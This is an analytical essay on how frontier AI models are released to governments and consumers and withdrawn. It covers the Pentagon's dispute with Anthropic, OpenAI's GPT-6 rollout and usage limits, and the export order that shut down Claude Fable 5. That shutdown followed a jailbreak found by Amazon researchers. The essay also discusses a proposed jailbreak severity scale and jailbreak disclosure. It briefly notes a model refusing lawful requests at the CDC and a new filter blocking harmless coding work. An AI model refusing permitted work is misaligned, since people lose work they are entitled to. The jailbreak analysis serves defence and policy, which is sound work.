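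Classified networks used to wait much longer for new models. Microsoft confirmed in May 2024 that GPT-4 was available in its Top Secret cloud, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). OpenAI had launched the model 14 months earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about seven months to reach Amazon's Top Secret cloud. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI launched in December 2025, reached Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds the following month, according to Microsoft's *Announcing GPT 5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government*. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but a year's wait is no longer necessary.

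### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had completed most of the steps required of a government supplier. The Pentagon granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude had FedRAMP High and IL4/5 authorisation by June 2025. In July, the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude Gov's two remaining bans were in force throughout.

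In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but wanted to keep the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons without people, and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible.

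Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department didn't want mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. The department objected to a supplier having a say in these decisions. At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department.

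If the Pentagon had no plans for such uses, a ban would have had little effect on it. But Parnell's assurance didn't fully address Anthropic's worry about surveillance that might be legal because the law was out of date. An "all lawful uses" clause would permit that surveillance.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he warned, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both dangerous and essential. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company.

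Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. It was the first time the designation had been applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

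### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. A California judge blocked the government's actions in late March while the case continued, according to Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. It was reluctant to interfere in the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. Their final rulings also went in opposite directions:

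| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | August 27 | September 25 |
| What it reviewed | Trump's order to all agencies, the ban on contractors' business with Anthropic, and a designation under one procurement law | A designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The government won, 2–1 |
| View of the risk | The government had no sound basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model | The Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk |

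The California court held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The court also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, telling it "we are very close here".

Both rulings can stand because they cover different orders. Together they appear to let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems, but not ban contractors from all other business with Anthropic. Their reasoning is harder to reconcile, because the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation and the California court found two.

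On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the case was still open in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

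### Putting conditions on government use

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the best argument for the government. It says that officials accountable to the president and the public should make decisions about war, and that a supplier that can withhold, alter or limit an important technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. A commander who relies on Claude during an operation would have good reason to worry about a contract dispute with Anthropic.

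That worry is more convincing for future models than for one the Pentagon already has. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back door into Claude once it is running on a national security system. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings people can't fully inspect. Anthropic does control how it trains the next version and whether to supply it, but every other developer has the same control over its own models. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to have several suppliers and a plan for replacing each one, but a weaker reason to punish one of them.

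Nobody in the case disputed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. A developer that sets conditions should therefore expect to lose the contract, but Anthropic stood to lose much more. It gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping entirely may be easier for a contractor than proving that it never uses Claude in its Pentagon work, even if the law allows it to use Claude elsewhere.

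Developers should settle their conditions of use before the government comes to depend on a model, and agree with officials on how the government would switch to another. They could also tie some limits to evidence, for example by requiring human approval of each strike until the model passes an agreed reliability test. Officials might find that easier to accept than a permanent ban, though even a temporary limit would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses".

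Agreeing to unrestricted lawful use wouldn't remove every restriction, because a model trained to refuse certain requests may refuse a lawful one, as commercial Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A developer that makes this promise therefore has to check that its model will comply, or tell the customer where it won't.

Anthropic continued to work with other parts of the government after the Pentagon refused to buy its products for the armed forces. The California court noted that by August, officials were discussing working with the company on Mythos, its strongest model, in several sensitive areas.

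### Government access in the UK

In the UK, too, a department that wants to offer a service using a model has to arrange its own access, even if the AI Security Institute has already tested the model. In early 2025, OpenAI was working with the UK government on a chatbot for the government's public website, according to The Verge. The public would use such a service, so a department has to check whether the chatbot's answers about tax or benefits are right, which a test of hacking skills can't establish.

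Departments outside the United States also depend on decisions made in Washington. The export order in June would have shut down a British service built only on Fable 5, even if the department had a valid contract and had completed its own checks. A foreign government that uses an American model for an essential service therefore needs a second model ready, preferably one the same order wouldn't cut off.

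## Release to consumers

People with their own ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini accounts can use a new model as soon as the developer enables it for them, without waiting for a procurement team to approve it or an administrator to switch it on. But they also have nobody to test the model for them or decide what it may access, so they depend heavily on the developer's default settings.

### Who sees the new model

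Price usually matters most. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's plans for individuals ranged from free to $500 a month. From October 8, after the company had brought the GPT-6 family to the ordinary chat window, they gave access to these models:

| Plan | Main model in ordinary chat | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free and Go | GPT-6 Luna | No |
| Plus, $20 a month | GPT-6 Sol | In Work and Codex only |
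| Pro, $100 to $500 a month | GPT-6 Sol | In chat, Work and Codex, with a faster version on the $500 plan |

Go is a paid plan, but its subscribers get the same chat model as free users. A customer who wants the stronger model therefore has to check which plans include it.

Free users also get new models, but usually smaller ones and later. GPT-5.6 Luna became their default chat model on August 6, four weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol became generally available, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). With GPT-6, the gap in ChatGPT shrank to one day. Paid plans started getting Sol on October 7 and free users started getting Luna on October 8, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). This was still five weeks after Astra's launch, and free users didn't get Astra itself. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-6 Astra is here* noted that when Astra came out, OpenAI hadn't said whether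 or when free users would get it.

Country and device tend to affect access to new features more than access to the model. OpenAI has no separate country list for GPT-5.6, so people can use it wherever ChatGPT is available, if their plan includes it. But OpenAI offered its personal finance feature only in the United States, first to paying subscribers and then, from October 2, to free users.

Because a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can add it to an existing chat app without releasing a new one. A new kind of product often does need a new app. On September 29 OpenAI introduced dots, agents powered by Astra that keep working between conversations. Subscribers could create a dot only in the desktop app or a desktop browser, so people who used ChatGPT only on a phone could not create one, even with the right plan.

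Two people with the same plan, country and app may also get a model at different times, because developers often switch it on for a small share of accounts and then increase the share. Suppose an app has 100 million users and its new model has a fault that affects one in 100,000. The fault would affect about 1,000 people if everyone got the model at once, but about ten if 1% of users got it first, and ten cases may be enough for staff to notice the problem and stop the rollout. A fault that affected only one user in ten million would have about a 90% chance of missing everyone in the first 1%, so a gradual rollout can't replace testing.

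When OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to GPT-5 in August 2025, some who had grown attached to GPT-4o were upset to lose it overnight. OpenAI restored it as an option within days. Sam Altman said the company had learned a lesson about changing a product overnight for so many people (Fortune, 2025). When OpenAI changed the default model again in May 2026, it gave everyone the new one but let paying subscribers keep the old one for three more months, according to NDTV. Free users had no transition period, although they can become just as attached to a model.

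### Two days in September

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra promised the model to selected organisations that day and to all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users "over the coming days". It gave no date for any of the plans. The rollout then went like this:

| Time in California | Who got Astra |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday, September 3 | Selected organisations in Daybreak |
| Friday, September 4, by the afternoon | Pro, Enterprise and Business Premium users, and API customers |
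| Friday, September 4, by early evening | Plus and standard Business users |

Pro subscribers were used to getting new models on launch day. When they couldn't use Astra, they filled OpenAI employees' launch posts with complaints, Free Press Journal reported. That evening, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, promised them compensation. On Friday, Altman called the rollout "messy" and apologised. He said he hoped people would be able to use the model over the weekend but couldn't promise it.

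OpenAI's schedule for releasing GPT-6 Astra was uncertain. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra现已登陆ChatGPT Work、Codex及API* (2026) that the Pro, Enterprise and Business Premium plans had the model, and that Plus and standard Business users might have to wait several more days. About two hours later, its *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026) reported that Altman had opened the model to them too.

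OpenAI therefore kept the promise in its launch post, which had told customers to expect a wait of days. The last paying group waited about one day. But the company had announced a major advance to everyone while letting almost nobody use it. It could have avoided much of the anger by saying in advance which plans would get access first and giving a rough date for each.

The order of the paying plans probably had little to do with safety. Pro and Plus subscribers got Astra with the same standard safeguards, and the few hours between the two releases were too short to learn much about misuse. Computing capacity is a better explanation. An OpenAI spokesperson mentioned it at the time and described Astra as a very large model, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. OpenAI also had a habit of serving the expensive plans first, and Hall noted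 that earlier models had reached the $100 and $200 plans before the $20 one.

Limited capacity is a weaker explanation for why Daybreak members got the model before everyone else, since OpenAI could have given it to a few thousand Pro subscribers on the first day. Starting with organisations it knew made more sense as a precaution, because this was its first model with a Critical cyber rating. However, a one-day head start gave those defenders very little time to fix anything.

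As compensation, paying users got one "banked" reset for each day they went without Astra, counting from September 3. A reset restores a subscriber's used-up allowance, and a banked one can be saved until they need it. This was a sensible way to apologise that put little strain on scarce computing capacity, because people would use their resets on different days. The resets were valuable to programmers who often ran out of usage, but subscribers who never reached the limit had no use for them.

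OpenAI also refused to let people pay to skip the queue. Subscribers could buy credits for extra usage, but credits didn't bring earlier access.

### GPT-6.2 arrives in one day

On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users in Work and Codex, and to developers through the API. Both models met the Critical threshold for cyber ability, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Astra was also the first model that OpenAI released outside the company after rating it High for AI self-improvement. A high risk rating evidently doesn't force OpenAI to release a model to subscribers in stages.

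Two things probably made this launch simpler. By November OpenAI had run safeguards for a Critical model in public for more than ten weeks, and it tightened them again for the new release. The new Astra also seems to be cheaper to run. OpenAI cut the API price by 20% and reported that the model beat the first version on a test of long professional tasks at less than a third of the cost. Prices don't show a developer's costs, but a model that finishes the same work with fewer tokens should leave capacity for more people.

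OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but scrapped it because it didn't meet the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests. So subscribers kept the original Astra until November.

OpenAI continued to stage releases. In late September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, the smaller model in that generation, to Pro users first and then to Plus, Business, Enterprise and Edu users. The rollout did not draw the complaints that Astra had, perhaps because Sol was a modest update and OpenAI had announced the order on release day.

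### Rationing a model people already pay for

A subscriber who has access to a new model may still not be able to use it very much. OpenAI's limits for September 2026 show how it divided the supply of GPT-6 Pro, the version of Astra in the ordinary chat window:

| Plan | GPT-6 Pro messages in chat |
| --- | --- |
| Pro, $200 a month | 200 a week |
| Pro, $100 a month | 50 a week |
| Business Standard | 15 a month |
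| Plus, $20 a month | None |
| Free and Go | None, but unlimited everyday text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna |

The $200 plan allowed four times as many messages per week as the $100 plan. Over a month of about 4.3 weeks, someone who used every message paid about 46 cents per message on the $100 plan and 23 cents on the $200 plan.

The real difference between the plans was larger because OpenAI counted messages to an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, differently on each. On the $100 plan, these messages counted toward the same 50 a week. The $200 plan had a separate allowance of 170 a day for the older model, with a combined limit of 200 a day across both models. A subscriber to that plan could therefore send the two models up to 1,390 messages a week, about 28 times as many as on the $100 plan.

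Few people would send that many, which is presumably why OpenAI could offer it. The pricing also gives anyone who regularly runs out on the $100 plan a reason to upgrade. Someone who asks six or seven hard questions a day has enough on the $100 plan and would gain nothing from the extra allowance on the $200 plan.

When $200 subscribers reached the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically moved them to GPT-5.6 at a medium thinking level. They could keep working with the weaker model, but someone in the middle of a difficult legal or medical question might not realize why the answers had changed.

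OpenAI instead limited free users by model size. Luna is cheap to run, so the company could afford to remove the limit on text chats, though limits on file uploads, images and voice remained. This seems a reasonable way to serve a very large group, since most everyday questions don't need the best model. But people who can't pay have no way to use the best model for the occasional question that needs it.

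These allowances can change after someone has subscribed. On September 29 OpenAI told some $200 subscribers that it would reduce their allowances in Work and Codex. A month later it cancelled the reduction and doubled the allowance of subscribers already on the lower level. Also on September 29, it introduced the $500 plan, which included a faster version of Astra that people on the other Pro plans couldn't get even by buying credits. An annual budget based on the launch-day limits could have been wrong within a month.

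### How Anthropic and Google did it

Anthropic planned to include Claude Fable 5 in subscriptions for only the first two weeks. Many people could try it, but they would soon have to decide whether to pay more to keep using it. They had less than two weeks in the end, because Anthropic took the model offline on June 12 after the US export order.

Google limited Gemini 4 Carbon to consumers who paid at least $100 a month for AI Ultra. Less than a month earlier, it had let subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan use Gemini 4 Argon.

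Anthropic's approach gives more people access to a new model, while Google's is more predictable for those who get it. Losing a model after two weeks may annoy subscribers more than never having had it, as the reaction to GPT-5 suggests. But a short period of wide access shows a developer how ordinary people use a model, including those who would never pay $100 a month. For finding faults, ordinary people's use is more informative than that of a small group of enthusiasts.

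### Safety checks for the general public

Most tests before a launch measure what a skilled attacker could do with the model. A consumer launch also needs tests of how the model might harm an ordinary person who is young, ill or in distress. Developers can't prevent this harm by vetting customers, because they can't interview hundreds of millions of people and because the person at risk is often the user.

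To protect minors, developers first have to identify them. OpenAI applies extra safeguards to users it believes are under 18 and has trained GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid romantic role-play with them, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Developers that rely on age estimates will misclassify some adults and some minors. They can reduce the harm from these mistakes by making the default experience safe for teenagers mistaken for adults and by giving adults a quick way to prove their age.

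Some products exclude minors. OpenAI limited dots to people aged 18 and over, which is understandable because the agent can act in a person's other apps while they are away. The company set the same limit for a coding feature that only suggests the user's next message. It gave no reason, and the risk to minors isn't obvious.

When a model has many users, even a low rate of harmful answers to people in crisis can affect thousands of them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week. If a new model gave 1% of them a harmful answer, it would affect about 12,000 people a week.

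A developer has to check that a new model recognises when a person is in crisis, refuses to give information about methods of self-harm, and directs the person to a crisis line or someone they trust. It also has to test long conversations, because a person in crisis may talk to a model for hours, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. Tests that use single messages could miss this problem.

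Users may get an answer from a different model than the one they chose. On the Plus and Pro plans, OpenAI no longer automatically moves difficult questions to a higher level of thinking, but ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons. Developers therefore have to check these switches, as well as the model itself, each time they add a model.

Mass misuse, such as spam and fraud, is harder to control in a free app, where anyone can open an account, than in a programme for 50 organisations. OpenAI's limit on free text chats slowed down abusers as well as saving computing power. After removing the limit in August, OpenAI had to rely more on detecting suspicious accounts. It says that its abuse-prevention safeguards still apply and that it may temporarily restrict an account.

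Giving free users a smaller model keeps Astra's hacking skills away from accounts the developer knows little about, but it does less to prevent spam, which doesn't require a model as capable as Astra. OpenAI was already worried about automated spam in 2019, when its best model was GPT-2. For this kind of misuse, a developer has to test the cheapest model in the family as carefully as the strongest one, because far more people will have it.

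### Why Europe sometimes waits

European consumers used to wait for whole products. Google released Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini, in the United States and the United Kingdom in March 2023, but not in the European Union until July. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said Google hadn't given it enough information about how the chatbot would protect personal data. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to assess the risks to individuals before starting high-risk processing of their data, and regulators can demand to see the assessment.

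The Digital Markets Act can also cause delays, because it requires the largest platforms to make some of their features work with rivals' products. Apple blamed this law when it announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU. They reached European iPhones the following spring, about five months after American ones. Apple had an interest in weakening the law, so its explanation isn't neutral evidence that the delay was necessary.

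In 2026, OpenAI's new models generally reached Europe without an extra delay. GPT-5.6 was available to eligible users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 in chat globally on October 7. But at launch, the company excluded Pro subscribers in those three places from Dots, its agent built on Astra, though they could use Astra itself.

OpenAI gave no reason for the exclusion, but data protection is a plausible one, because a dot may read a person's email and calendar and keep acting on what it finds. OpenAI mentioned the exclusion only for Pro, a personal plan, and not for Business Premium, which would fit how European law divides responsibility. In a workplace account, the employer normally decides why and how the service uses personal data, while OpenAI is responsible for more of those decisions when it sells to an individual.

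A developer planning a European launch can separate the model from the features that use the most personal data, and start the legal assessment of those features well before the model is ready. It should also tell European subscribers what is missing before they pay, since their plan may include less than the American plan of the same name.

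## Withdrawing a model and restoring access

Customers can also lose a model they are already using. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone after the US Commerce Department ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. It had launched both models three days earlier, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of Fable 5, for approved organisations.

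| Date (Eastern Time) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches both models |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take them down |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order arrives |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
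| July 1 | Fable returns in Anthropic's own products |

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone. The account of the call comes from a source at Anthropic quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

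The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national access, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

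US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Lutnick's order used the same idea, so Anthropic couldn't comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. It also had to exclude foreigners inside the United States, such as a French engineer working in San Francisco.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. AI companies don't usually ask for a user's nationality at sign-up, and anyone can disguise their location with a virtual private network, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out. Anthropic would also have needed to know the nationality of every employee of its business customers. It couldn't have checked everyone's passport that evening, though passport checks might have let some Americans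 back in after a few weeks.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### How serious was the finding?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

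Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials also worried about access to Mythos from China, which may have been another reason for the order. That would help explain why the order covered Mythos and focused on foreigners, since a hole in Fable's filters would help American criminals as much as foreign ones. But Anthropic's account of how the dispute ended discusses only Amazon's finding.

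Anthropic called that finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the flaws Fable had identified were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight succeeded. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the same rule applied to everyone.

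Most outside security experts who spoke publicly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She found the method easy to use but thought the ability it unlocked was more useful to defenders than to attackers. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", as The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports.

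The 100 signatures add less evidence than they seem to, because the only outside expert known to have seen the report was Moussouris, whom Anthropic had chosen. Still, the comparison with other models is strong evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, and the government has published nothing that contradicts it.

Officials could have had a reason to act quickly even if they were wrong about the jailbreak. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues for stopping access first and settling the technical dispute afterwards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz dismissed the jailbreak finding, but in *The Once And Future Fable #3* he thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down when the government asked. He would give officials some deference when they say there is an emergency, then examine their evidence afterwards.

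This is a reasonable rule for a pause of a day or two. It is harder to apply when, as Anthropic says happened, officials demand that a company remove two products within 90 minutes and give no details of the threat. A company that always complied with such demands would in effect give officials a power that Congress hasn't given them.

### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers doubted that the government had the power to issue the order. The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The department had sent such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

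A model's weights are the easiest part to treat as an export, but Fable's users never receive them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares using Fable to cloud computing, which the Commerce Department has treated as a service outside export controls. The article calls the government's probable reading of those controls "a considerable stretch". In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls clearly covered it.

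The rule cited in the letter also concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered citizens of every foreign country. The government could argue that giving users access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because they can copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

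A developer that ignores an order because of these doubts risks criminal penalties if it later loses in court. In practice, it has to switch the model off before challenging the order.

### Who got access back first

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On June 26, Lutnick removed its licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, which Anthropic described as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick's letter also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed offline for another five days.

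This sequence makes sense if the main question is who will use a model. Commerce had considered "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up with someone else, which is easier to judge for a power company than for millions of app users. Officials also accepted the foreign employees of approved organisations, dropping the individual nationality test that had made the original order impossible to apply. Mythos partners abroad still had to wait. According to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirements again.

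When Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, Anthropic announced that Fable would return worldwide the next day in the Claude apps, its coding tool and its API. Cloud customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got it back soon afterwards, so companies that had chosen a cloud provider for its reliability waited longer than those that bought directly from Anthropic.

After Fable came back, Anthropic let subscribers use up to half their weekly allowance on it until July 7, then extended the period to July 12, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Including the days before the shutdown, subscribers got about two weeks in total, roughly what Anthropic had promised at launch.

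### What the new filter cost ordinary users

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block Amazon's method. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stopped the method more than 99% of the time. Government testers at CAISI tried both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see why the whole model had to stay offline for more than two weeks.

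The new filter also blocked more harmless requests from ordinary programmers during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave a figure for how well the filter stopped Amazon's method, but not for how many more harmless requests it blocked. Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix this problem and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about blocking the method but right about the side effects. Anthropic didn't relax its rules on finding software flaws until September, with Fable 5.1.

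Anthropic also made commitments to the government. It promised to:

- give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance national security abilities, along with their safeguards, and lend its own staff to help with the tests
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes
- provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research
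- work towards a shared voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of this extended work that Anthropic was already doing under its testing agreement and the June 2 executive order. The promise to report jailbreaks most directly addresses what went wrong, since officials had apparently learned of this jailbreak from Amazon.

### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale and drafted it with several partners, including Amazon. The draft, published in early July, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

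Suppose a tester spends three months finding a jailbreak that makes a model write working attacks on office routers, and tells only the developer. No public tool can write such attacks, and they would save an expert weeks of work. They work on routers from a dozen manufacturers but not on other equipment. Anyone who knows the jailbreak can get an attack on the second try.

| Factor | What it measures | Rating for the router case |
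| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | High, because it saves experts work that no public tool can do |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | Middling, because it covers many routers but nothing else |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the method into an attack | High, because it works on the second try |
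| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the method | Zero, because it took months to find and remains confidential |

The developer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which it can raise but never lower. In the router case, it might raise the level if the problem would take months to fix, or if one of the attacks used a serious unknown flaw in a very common router.

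The rating can also change over time. If the tester posted the method online, discoverability would rise from zero to the maximum. If a free model could later write the same attacks, capability gain would fall to zero, and a jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0. Router owners would be in more danger than before, but because of the free model rather than the jailbreak. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before anyone knew about it would have been severe, but one that reveals it today gives attackers nothing new.

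This is a sensible way to judge one jailbreak, but it also suits Anthropic. Going by the company's own tests, Amazon's finding would presumably score zero for capability gain, so the scale would have classed the reason for the shutdown as informational. Standards could also slip across the industry, because each developer can point to what rivals' models already do, and each new release makes the next jailbreak look less serious.

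By contrast, 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreak reports, bases 40 per cent of the score in its *Jailbreak Evaluation* on how many developers and models a method works on, so a technique that defeats everyone's safeguards scores higher. The score is useful for deciding what the industry should fix first, but it doesn't show whether withdrawing a particular model would protect anyone.

A shared scale also doesn't settle who does the scoring. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers dispute the severity of jailbreaks outsiders report and decide alone how quickly to fix them. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed in November a similar system modelled on CVSS, the standard score for software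 flaws. A score agreed by a developer and an independent tester would be more convincing to officials than one from the developer alone.

### When to pause, and who decides

Anthropic has promised to start protective measures as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, and to have staff watching for reports at all hours. These commitments wouldn't have resolved the dispute in June, when the two sides disagreed about how severe the problem was.

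A developer could therefore also agree to a short pause whenever a credible source reports something serious and nobody can assess it within a few hours. If it paused one function for two days ten times a year, and every report was a false alarm, customers would lose that function for 20 days, slightly longer than they lost the whole model in June over one report.

Someone at the company has to be able to order a pause in access at night or on a weekend without waiting for a meeting. That person shouldn't be responsible for the product's sales. The developer should also give officials a contact who can look at their evidence straight away.

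Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards. At a minimum, an order should state the threat, cover only the users or functions involved, expire unless officials renew it, and explain what the developer must do to end it. Officials could share secret evidence with a few cleared employees instead of publishing it.

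### What to switch off first

A developer should try to cut off the dangerous use before it cuts off whole groups of customers. Which group comes next depends on the problem:

| Problem | Switch off first | Keep running if possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A jailbreak of the public version | The type of request involved, then new and unverified accounts | Ordinary use and vetted defenders |
| Stolen access to the restricted version | The affected organisation's keys, then any supplier it shares with others | The public version |
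| A model that acts outside its instructions | Agents that can change real systems, including the developer's own | Chat without access to tools |
| A legal order about certain users | Those users, or everyone if the developer can't identify them | Older models |

Fable was well suited to the first approach because it already passed risky requests to an Opus model. According to Sacks, officials would have accepted a fix instead of a withdrawal. Anthropic might have satisfied them with a crude temporary filter that sent all security-related coding to Opus, but it would have had to build the filter within hours.

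Developers could ask business customers to confirm in advance which of their staff an export order might cover. Some customers could then keep using the model, but they would have to sort their employees by nationality and cut off access for some of them. Many companies might reasonably prefer to lose the model for a few weeks.

### What customers need as a fallback

Anthropic's other models kept working during the shutdown, so customers could switch to Opus 4.8. Fable had been out for only three days, and few companies are likely to have built much around it. A shutdown a year after launch would have broken far more software.

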